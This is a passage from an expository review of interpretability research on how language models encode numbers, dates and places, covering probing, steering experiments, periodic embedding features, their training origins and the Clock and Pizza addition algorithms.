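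In the mathematical Qwen, the direction separating odd from even numbers was 88.8 degrees from the magnitude direction. This fits the idea that the model stores parity separately from size, but two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would also be close to 90 degrees apart.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for magnitude in single MLP neurons. They gave 17 models, from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, the prompt "The number is $n$" for each $n$ from 1 to 40. Every model had neurons whose activity closely followed the number, but the shape of the response depended on how they chose the neurons. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily. When they ranked them by how well a quadratic curve fitted, they also found neurons that peaked at a middle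 value. These made up 23% of the top 30 in Llama-3.1-8B and none of the top 30 in several Qwen models.

They then replaced each numeral with its word, so that "17" became "seventeen". Two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one that peaks near 18 and one that changes steadily with the number, responded almost identically to both forms, with a correlation of 0.96. Since the word contains no digits, neither the digits nor their count can explain the match. These two are examples, and the average correlation across all the model's peaked neurons was lower, at 0.65. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.30 to 0.51 in the model families where the match was strongest. Wu and colleagues call the peaked neurons partly independent of format.

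The range of 1 to 40 is too short to show whether these neurons follow a linear or a logarithmic scale, or even whether they respond to size alone. A neuron that follows a wave of period 100 would also have a single peak between 1 and 40 if the wave peaked near 18.

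## How are years, ages and sizes of things represented?

In almost all the experiments so far, the prompt contained the numbers, but a model can also recall a number it learned in training. When asked "In what year was Karl Popper born?", for example, Llama 2 answers 1902. Between the name and the answer, the model has to add information to the residual stream that determines the year. Researchers usually look for this information at the last token of the name, because earlier work on factual recall found that early and middle MLP layers write information about a person or place there.

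### Reading dates and places from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected nearly 187,000 names of places, people, works and news headlines, each with a location or a date. They ran every name through Llama 2 and fitted a linear probe to the vector at its last token. They used ridge regression, which penalises large probe weights to limit overfitting. The table shows how much of the variation the probes explained for names left out of the fitting ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction), 60% of the way through the layers:

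| Names | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
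| News headlines | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units did little or no better than linear ones. The best probe for historical figures is still imprecise, with an $R^2$ of 0.835 and so a typical error of about 41% of the standard deviation of the dates.

A probe can also predict coordinates that the model does not represent. If Llama had a separate feature for each country and no coordinates, the probe could assign each feature the coordinates of its country's centre and place every city there. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries or centuries out of the fitting. They scored each name by the share of other names whose predictions fell closer to its true point than its own did, so 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, this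 error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 when centuries were.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) disputes what such results show. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, and averaged the vectors of the words in each name. With no network to process the names, these averages still predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57. Predictions from Llama were considerably better, but mostly because they put people in the right century and places in the right country. Within a century or country, predictions from every representation ordered the items poorly. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, available for 63% of the people, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death.

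The test with unseen centuries does not answer this objection, because people from neighbouring centuries share much of the vocabulary that surrounds their names, and a probe could use that vocabulary to put a century in the right place among the others. Marcus had objected earlier, in *muddles about models*, that correlations with space and time do not amount to a causal model of the world. Researchers can at least test the narrower claim that the model uses the direction a probe finds.

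### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui ran such a test in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). For each of six properties, they drew 1,000 well-known people or places from the database Wikidata and asked the model a question about each one. They recorded the model's numeric answer and the vector at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

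They then fitted partial least squares regression, as AlQuabeh and colleagues did with plain numbers, here with the answers as the target. After the first direction, $w_1$, the method can add further directions that account for what remains. With $k$ directions, the prediction for a vector $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, w_i \cdot (x - \bar{x})$$

where bars mark averages and the $c_i$ are fitted coefficients. The target $y$ is the model's own answer, whether or not it is true. The fit therefore measures how well the vector predicts what the model will say, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted the true dates. The table gives the best $R^2$ for each model, with the number of directions that reached 95% of it in Llama 2 13B:

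| Property | Llama 2 13B | Directions needed | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Population | 0.79 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Fits to shuffled answers or random vectors found nothing. The result agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's but needs far fewer dimensions. Their compressed probes needed 50 to 100 because they used principal components, which are computed without using the target.

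To see whether the directions matter, Heinzerling and Inui added a multiple of one direction to the vectors around the end of the name. They did this in five neighbouring layers at once, since later layers can undo a change made in only one. The multiple ran from −1 to 1, where 1 corresponds to the largest value in the data used for fitting. These are some of Llama 2 13B's answers about Popper and about the population of Zittau, a town in Germany:

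| Multiple | Popper's birth year, first direction | Popper's birth year, fifth direction | Zittau's population, first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |

The answers mostly move in the right direction, but in jumps. Along the first direction, the model's answer for Popper's birth year falls to 1619 at −0.4 and returns to 1888 at −0.8. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model favours numerals common in its training text, such as 7.5 billion, which was once the population of the Earth. The first direction predicts the answer best, but the fifth was better for changing it, giving a more orderly sequence.

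They repeated the edits on 100 new people or places per property and measured the rank correlation between the multiple and the answer. It was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. A rank correlation only measures order, so 0.84 does not mean that an edit of a given size changes the year by a predictable amount. Surprisingly, elevation was the hardest property to read from the vectors but one of the easiest to change. AlQuabeh and colleagues also found population harder to read than birth year in two Llama 3 models, and suggest this is because texts give approximate and changing figures for population.

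### One direction for each property, or one for "more"?

If the model had a separate direction for birth years, pushing its activations along that direction should not change its answers about a city's elevation. Heinzerling and Inui tested this by pushing along each property's direction while asking about other properties. In Llama 2 7B, the average rank correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. In Llama 2 13B, it was 0.85 and 0.58. The 0.85 has a reported spread of only 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with the separate figures for longitude and population, so the two sets of numbers probably come from different calculations.

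Heinzerling and Inui propose that the smaller model represents many properties in a shared space that runs from small to large, and that the context turns a position there into a year or a height. The larger model would add more specific directions. Some side effects may reflect real links between properties. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed death years with a correlation of 0.68, and someone born a century later should also die later. Places at high elevation also tend to have small populations. But such links can hardly explain an average correlation of 0.53 across unrelated properties. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a push that shifts a year by 100 changes an elevation by 100 metres or by a similar share of the usual range of elevations. Knowing this would help to separate the explanations.

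For a single property, the same directions seem to work across different kinds of things. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole type of name, such as all natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data, Llama-2-70B's average error on the omitted types rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for places worldwide and did not change for historical figures. For songs, films and books, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still ordered these works well, so its main error was to shift the omitted type as a whole along the timeline.

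### Does the model use the direction?

Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights align with their probe directions. They found one in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B whose activity has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values in prompts ending "was written in 19", the model's prediction for the next digit changed for a song, a film and a book. These three examples support the conclusion that this neuron can affect a predicted date. Gurnee and Tegmark draw a stronger conclusion, taking the existence of such neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses the features their probes detect.

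To say who is older, a model must recall two birth years and compare them. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". They found the birth-year direction with partial least squares and pushed the second person's vector along it. This changed the model's answer much more often than pushing it along a random direction did. The effect occurred only in the first half of the layers and was similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For questions about which of two places lies further north, the advantage over a random direction was small, but Llama answered only 56% of those questions correctly even without the intervention.

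El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts both years and then uses them to answer. But their measure counts any change of answer, even though making Messi younger should only change "no" to "yes". A direction that merely confused the model about Messi would therefore also score well. The comparison with random directions reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared how well information can be read from a direction with how much the direction affects the model's answer. They gave Llama-2-7B the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, each followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit is the decade. At layer 8, they took the vectors for two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and swapped their positions along one direction. If the model uses that direction,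 its answer for the first person should move to the 1980s.

They found the direction in three ways. Ordinary least squares gives the probe that predicts the birth year most accurately. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, and they chose the penalty's strength by how well the resulting swaps worked. The third method, similar to the one Juan and colleagues used with Gemma, trains the direction on the swaps themselves and ignores how well it predicts the birth year.

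| Direction | Birth-year variation it fails to explain | Typical miss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 7% | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge regression | 25% | 2.7 decades |
| Trained on the swaps | 69% | 2.5 decades |

Without any swap, the typical miss is also 3.7 decades, so the direction that reads the birth year best has no effect at all. The weight that a probe gives to each principal component of the vectors explains why:

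$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the component with the birth year, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the vectors along the component, $n$ is the number of people and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Every component has some covariance with the birth year, if only by chance. Ordinary least squares sets $\lambda$ to 0, so where the vectors barely vary, dividing a chance covariance by a tiny $\sigma^2$ gives a large weight. A test on new people would have shown that this probe was useless, since its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small artificial network, an equally useless probe passed such a test.

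As $\lambda$ grows large, the ridge direction approaches the direction of covariance with the target, which is the first direction partial least squares finds. That may be why Heinzerling and Inui's edits worked. Yet even the direction trained on the swaps moved the answer only part of the way and left 69% of the variation in birth year unexplained. This agrees with Heinzerling and Inui's finding that birth year occupies several dimensions, though Emneby and colleagues tested only one model.

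### Years as points in time

Those dimensions may form a curve. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), Modell used Gurnee and Tegmark's data to fit a curved path for time in Llama 2 7B. Moving the vectors along this path changed the release years the model gave for famous songs, films and books. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) attributes such curves to how often words for nearby times occur together in text.

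Written years may also have a structure that other numbers lack. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, then repeated the task with the same numerals described as numbers. They compared the ratings with three distances. Two are the logarithmic distance and the edit distance that Marjieh and colleagues used. The third counts from a reference year $R$:

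$$d(i,j) = \big|\log|R-i| \pm \log|R-j|\big|$$

with a minus sign if both years lie on the same side of $R$ and a plus sign if they lie on opposite sides. With $R = 2025$, the distance from 2015 to 2020 is about 15 times that from 1915 to 1920, so years blur together as they recede from the present.

Li and colleagues set $R$ to 2025 in advance instead of fitting it. To estimate it separately, they looked for the stretch of years where neighbours received the lowest similarity ratings. Five models had a fairly clear one. For these, the table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explains:

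| Model | As numbers: logarithm | As numbers: reference year | As years: logarithm | As years: edit distance | As years: reference year | Estimated reference year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 2010 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 2012 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 2020 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2011 |
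| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 2024 |

For numbers, the plain logarithm fitted best in nine of the 12 models. For years, the reference distance fitted best in six, including a small Qwen model where it explained only 3.5% of the variation. Li and colleagues describe this as most models, though it is only half, but the word "year" clearly changes the ratings. The logarithm's good fit for numbers is weak evidence of compression in this range, because the last step on a logarithmic scale is still about 60% as long as the first.

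The reference formula oddly puts 2015 further from 2035 than from 1525, because it adds the two logarithms whenever a pair straddles 2025. A better formula might fit the ratings more closely. The estimated reference years may also have a simpler explanation than a sense of the present. Recent years have many documented events, which make each one distinctive, while there is little text about 2300 or 2400. Models that only turn text into vectors showed a similar pattern, giving future years much the same vectors, and Li and colleagues think this pattern contributes to the ratings.

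Li and colleagues found neurons in the ten open models that responded more strongly to "Year:" than to "Number:" before the same digits. In several larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest around a particular year and rose for earlier and later years. Linear probes could read the plain logarithmic distance in early layers and the reference distance in later ones. But the probes used vectors from the rating task, so in the last layers they may have read the rating the model was about to give. Li and colleagues did not alter any of these neurons or directions, so their study doesn't show whether the models use them to judge dates.

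## Where do these encodings come from in training?

Embeddings start as random vectors, so any information they contain about a number's parity, last digit or size must come from the training data and how the network learns from it. Researchers study this by training models on different or altered data and comparing the resulting number vectors.

### Addition alone, or text first

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition twice, once starting from weights pretrained on text and once from random weights. The task covered every pair of numbers from 0 to 260, about 68,000 pairs, with 10% held out for testing. The pretrained copy answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly, and the other answered 94.44%. The copy without pretraining lacked short-period Fourier components in both its embeddings and the logits from its last 15 layers, and its answers were often off by exactly one. A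 model that can place a sum roughly on a number line but can't tell odd from even would make such errors.

GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from random weights. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the pretrained embeddings, froze them, and trained all the other layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100% in each of five runs with different random seeds.

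Pretrained embeddings therefore contain something that helps a model learn addition and that the small model did not learn from the sums alone. The experiment doesn't show that the periodic part is what helps, because these embeddings also arrange numbers by size. A sharper test would use frozen embeddings with only the short periods removed.

### Spikes without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues asked what in the text produces the periods. They trained Transformers (the architecture of GPT and Llama), two linear recurrent networks (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2), which carry a running summary of the text forward, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design. Most had about 300 million parameters, and all were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. All of them developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did the static word embeddings GloVe and FastText.

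The spikes also appear without a model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. This is probably because round numbers are more common than their neighbours, and a bump at every tenth number contains all three periods. But the list has only one value per number, so it does not distinguish 43 from 47 if they are equally common.

Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish a spike from a readable feature, meaning that a linear probe can find a number's remainder from its embedding. They score the probe with Cohen's kappa,

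$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

where $p$ is the probe's accuracy and $T$ the number of possible remainders. Chance gives 0 and a perfect probe 100%. The table shows $\kappa$ for the last digit, with two optimizers, the rules that update a network's weights during training:

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
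| LSTM | – | near 0 |

A $\kappa$ of 85.4 means the probe correctly predicts the last digit of about 87% of numbers it was not trained on. Word2vec, another static embedding, reached 29.3, and the raw frequencies scored at chance.

### How variation can drown a periodic signal

A linear probe can separate the last digits if numbers that share one lie close together and the ten groups lie apart. The spectrum measures only the amount of each kind of variation. The earlier result for the last digit, which ties the spread of the group averages to the spectrum, holds for any period $T$ that divides $N$. With $\mu_r$ as the average embedding of the numbers with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ as the average of all $N$,

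$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r - \mu\rVert^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

where $\Phi_T$ is the total power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$. The power at all other frequencies above zero gives the variation within the groups.

Their example uses embeddings with a single coordinate, for the numbers 0 to 999:

$$e(n) = 5\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

The first term depends only on the last digit. In the second, $\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$ is the number without its last digit, and $B$ sets how much this part counts.

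| Number | Embedding with $B = 0.03$ | Embedding with $B = 31$ |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 30.09 | 123 |
| 37 | 35.09 | 128 |
| 41 | 5.12 | 129 |
| 47 | 35.12 | 159 |

With $B = 0.03$, the values for numbers ending in 7 all lie between 35 and 38, with no other values among them, so a linear probe can identify every last digit. With $B = 31$, they spread from 35 to 3,104 and mix with the values for other numbers, so that 37 lands next to 41. A linear probe can divide this line into at most ten intervals, one per digit, and gets only about 11% right. $\Phi_{10}$ is the same in both versions, as is the variance between the ten last-digit averages (206), but the variance within the groups grows from 0.75 to about 801,000. The peak at period 10 is still visible with $B = 31$, at 2.6 times the height of its neighbours.

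The theorem is less exact than this example. Its proof requires $B$ above 45, and at $B = 50$ the formula reduces to $5n$, a straight line with no peak at period 10. So the proof is about the power at certain frequencies, whether or not that power forms a spike. Fu and colleagues also claim that no linear probe can beat chance if $\Phi_T$ is zero, but this is true only for probes that rely on differences between averages. If four even numbers had the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 and four odd numbers had the values 3, −1, −1 and −1, both averages would be 0, but a threshold at 0 would classify six of the eight correctly.

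Real embeddings have many coordinates, and a probe can use any direction in which the groups differ more than they vary internally. Let $\lambda$ be the best such ratio of variance between groups to variance within them. Then

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N\,(T-1)\,v_{\max}} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,v_{\min}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest variances within groups along any direction. In the LSTM, $v_{\max}$ is 8,569 times $v_{\min}$, so for the last digit the two bounds are a factor of about 77,000 apart and the spike reveals almost nothing about $\lambda$. The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its $\lambda$ is about a hundred times smaller.

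The LSTM lacked residual connections, which give a Transformer its residual stream. When Fu and colleagues added them, the ratio of $v_{\max}$ to $v_{\min}$ fell to 1,048, and $\kappa$ rose from chance to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit, so the network's recurrent design was not the only obstacle. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

### What the surrounding text contributes

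To find the source of the readable features, Fu and colleagues trained the same Transformer while removing one kind of information at a time. In some runs they let each token attend only to a short window of text, and in others they divided the text into segments so that a number could see few or no other numbers. They also replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, which keeps natural sequences of numbers but separates them from their text. The most drastic change was to replace every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each occurs.

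| Training condition | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Random numbers | near 0 |

The spikes were nearly the same in every condition, including the last, so how often each number appears is enough to produce them. The readable features need context, and more than one kind helps. A model trained on segments with one number each can learn only from the words around that number, but it still does better than a model trained on natural number sequences in the wrong text. Fu and colleagues do not identify which phrases matter, though prices ending in 99 and amounts rounded to the nearest ten are plausible candidates.

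In the unaltered run, the probe was worse at predicting a number's remainder after division by 5 ($\kappa$ = 63.5) than its last digit, although the last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe for these remainders must group 2 with 7, which are opposite each other on a circle of period 10, so it also needs a clear circle of period 5 or 2.5.

Fu and colleagues also trained the unaltered and random-number models further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the unaltered model learned much faster. This is weak evidence that the readable features help, because a model pretrained with random numbers also misses everything else it could have learned about numbers from text.

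A shared origin in text would explain why Štefánik and colleagues found the number embeddings of different model families to be broadly interchangeable. OLMo 2 32B is harder to explain this way, because it also learned from ordinary text, yet Kadlčík and colleagues found that its embeddings deviate from the wave pattern. Fu and colleagues did not test that model.

### Sums that span several tokens

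Training on addition alone can also produce these encodings. Fu and colleagues trained the Transformer from random weights on sums, with two random seeds for each optimizer. When the numbers had up to nine digits, every run developed sharp spectral peaks, and probes for parity and for remainders mod 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, making each a single token, the probes stayed near chance. The spectra differed between optimizers and seeds, and with AdamW only one of the two runs learned to answer unseen sums.

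Long sums force the model to work with remainders. In 123948 + 456571 = 580519, the last tokens of the two numbers are 948 and 571. They add up to 1,519, but the model must write 519 and carry the 1. Each output token is therefore

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the tokens above it and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. Any circle whose period divides 1,000, such as 2, 5 or 10, handles the wrap from 999 to 0 correctly. The pressure reaches the embeddings because these models use the same matrix to read tokens and to score the next one. In a sum that stays below 1,000, nothing wraps, so many different arrangements work equally well. The formula holds exactly only if the groups of three digits line up, which tokenizers that cut from the left ensure only when the numbers have suitable lengths.

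Two further experiments support this explanation. On six-digit sums, readable features emerged when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit groups, but not when it made most of the numbers single tokens. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 15, the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 became readable, but in base 16 none did. They point out that 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, so a sum in these bases splits into two independent smaller problems, whereas 16 cannot be split this way. But parity is as easy to compute in base 16 as in base 10, so it is surprising that the model did not learn even that. Other bases that are powers of a single prime, such as 8 and 9, would test the explanation.

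This also explains the result of Zhou and colleagues. Their sums never exceeded 520, so each was a single token, and training on them from random weights did not push a model to develop features with periods 2, 5 and 10. Pretraining was essential for that task, but models can also learn these features from arithmetic with longer numbers.

Neither source explains all the features in large models. A probe on the embeddings of Llama 3 8B recovers the remainder after division by 3 almost perfectly. On the embeddings of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, a probe scores 84.4 for division by 7 and 92.0 for division by 9. None of 3, 7 and 9 divides 1,000, and Fu and colleagues' own models stayed near chance for these divisors.

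### From word counts to circles and curves

The experiments with altered text show that context matters, but they don't explain how counts of neighbouring words become a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive this mathematically for months and years. They start from $P_{ij}$, the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and compare it with $P_i P_j$, the value it would have if the words were independent:

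$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Methods like word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate $M$, so the table of these values largely fixes the geometry.

The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between two words in time or space. March and May should then be as strongly associated as October and December. In a table of the 12 months, each row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal components of any such table are waves that complete a whole number of cycles per year. If $x$ is the time of year, measured so that a year has length 2, a month's coordinates are

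$$a_1\cos \pi x,\quad a_1 \sin \pi x,\quad a_2\cos 2\pi x,\quad a_2\sin 2\pi x,\ \dots$$

In English Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them, at a rate set by a constant $\sigma$, which gives

$$a_n^2 \propto \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}$$

Slow waves are therefore the strongest. If $\sigma$ is 1, the wave with one cycle per year has 3.7 times the variance of the wave with two cycles. A plot of the two strongest components shows a circle, and the weaker components bend it out of the plane.

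Years do not wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve. The slowest wave rises or falls across the whole range and keeps the years in order, while faster waves add ripples. A linear probe can combine these waves into an approximately straight line. Its squared error with $r$ components should be roughly proportional to $1/r$, which agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that dates can be read from a limited number of components.

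Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B. The years of the two world wars distort the curve, though, because they appear so often in Wikipedia. "May" lies off the circle in the word vectors because it is also a verb, but Gemma places it correctly when the sentence makes clear that it is a month. Gemma processes years digit by digit, and its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar, which symmetry in time does not predict.

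Their proofs make further assumptions, including that the words are evenly spaced and that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues (each eigenvalue would represent a component's variance). But in real text, about half of the eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough to predict the shapes, but they generally cannot predict the waves' overall size.

To test how much depends on months occurring together, they set every month-to-month entry of $M$ to zero, as if the months were independent of one another. This approximates removing sentences that mention two months, but leaves the counts for every other pair of words unchanged. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "hurricane" are also seasonal, and their associations with the months are enough to reconstruct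 the circle. Ten strongly seasonal words sufficed, whereas the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The result resembles Fu and colleagues' run with one number per segment, in which numbers acquired readable last digits even though they never appeared together.

### Order first, parity later

Training on addition can also arrange number embeddings along an ordered curve. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, trained small networks on sums of two single-token numbers, starting from very small random weights. The number embeddings first formed an ordered curve and later split into odd and even groups.

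The early curve reflects which answers each number leads to. If the second number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to $N$, the answers for 37 run from 38 to $37 + N$ and those for 38 run from 39 to $38 + N$, so they overlap almost completely. The overlap between any two numbers' answers shrinks in proportion to the difference between the numbers, another case of translation symmetry. Information that depends on both operands enters the embeddings later because its effect on the updates involves more factors that start out tiny. The parity split shows that single-token addition can produce a periodic feature, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the result depends on how training proceeds.

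### Which encodings do these accounts explain?

| Account | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Separate decimal digits | Log-compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number frequencies and context (Fu and colleagues) | yes | last digit only | not tested |
| Multi-token addition (Fu and colleagues) | yes | last digit only | no |
| Symmetry in co-occurrence (Karkada and colleagues) | only if co-occurrence also repeats | no | order, but not compression |
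| Small networks learning addition (Yao and colleagues) | parity only | no | order, but not compression |

Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as a case for their theory but did not test plain numbers. If the association between two numbers fell exponentially with the distance between them, the theory would predict a smooth curve without short periods. A wave of period 10 would require 23 to occur near 33 more often than near 32, and the same pattern for every other last digit. If only round numbers occur unusually often near one another, the symmetry the theory relies on does not hold.

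No account explains why training would produce a separate tens digit. Fu and colleagues found that probes could read the last two digits of numbers up to 999,999 from the middle layers of models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, but a circle of period 100, combined with shorter ones, would allow this without a separate tens digit. In models that read one digit per token, the tokenizer already separates the digits.

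Translation symmetry counts against log compression, since it makes the distance from 1 to 2 equal to the distance from 101 to 102. Compression would follow if association depended on the ratio between numbers, so that 10 and 20 were linked as closely as 100 and 200. It could also arise because small numbers are more frequent and an efficient code would give them more room. Counting how often pairs of numbers occur together in a training corpus would help separate these explanations by showing whether association follows their difference or their ratio.

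## How can a model add two numbers by rotating a helix?

The Clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles on circles. Researchers first found it in networks much smaller than language models. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on sums modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. They worked out from its weights that it turned each number into points on a few circles and then combined the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method and described an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, which uses the midpoint between two points on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add ordinary numbers with a form of the Clock, applied to the generalized helix that fits their operands.

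### Adding the angles of 37 and 48

A model has no direct access to an angle, only to its cosine and sine. Two identities turn the coordinates of two angles into those of their sum:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

On the circle of period 10, 37 lies at 252 degrees, with coordinates (−0.309, −0.951), and 48 at 288 degrees, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The cosine of the sum is −0.10 − 0.90 = −1, and the sine is −0.29 + 0.29 = 0. The point (−1, 0) lies at 180 degrees, the position of the digit 5, and 37 + 48 = 85 does end in 5. The other circles work the same way:

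| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 48 | Sum of the angles | What the point shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, the same as 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, the same as 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | its last two digits are 85 |

Rotation needs no separate step to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. The period-100 angle depends on both the tens and units digits, so it already includes the extra ten from 7 + 8. On the period-10 circle, 7 + 8 goes past 360 degrees and ends at 5, so the ten drops out.

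The model then has to turn these points into a score for each possible answer $c$. On a circle of period $T$, comparing the point for $a+b$ with the point for $c$ gives

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}$$

This score equals 1 when $c$ has the right remainder and is lower otherwise. Adding the scores from several circles singles out the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five waves, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. The wave with 14 cycles nearly repeats every eight numbers, so it gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is 8 too high. If all five waves have equal strength, the right answer has a total score of 5, and the answer that is 8 too high has only 1.4. Waves of this form accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all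 the others improved it slightly.

### Using the midpoint instead

Each term in the two identities multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which a network cannot do by adding alone. The Pizza algorithm avoids these products. It averages the two points, which always gives a point on the line halfway between their angles. For 37 and 48 on the period-10 circle, the midpoint is at 270 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, again the position of the digit 5. Zhong and colleagues show that a network can get from the midpoint to the doubled angle using absolute values, which a simple MLP layer can compute.

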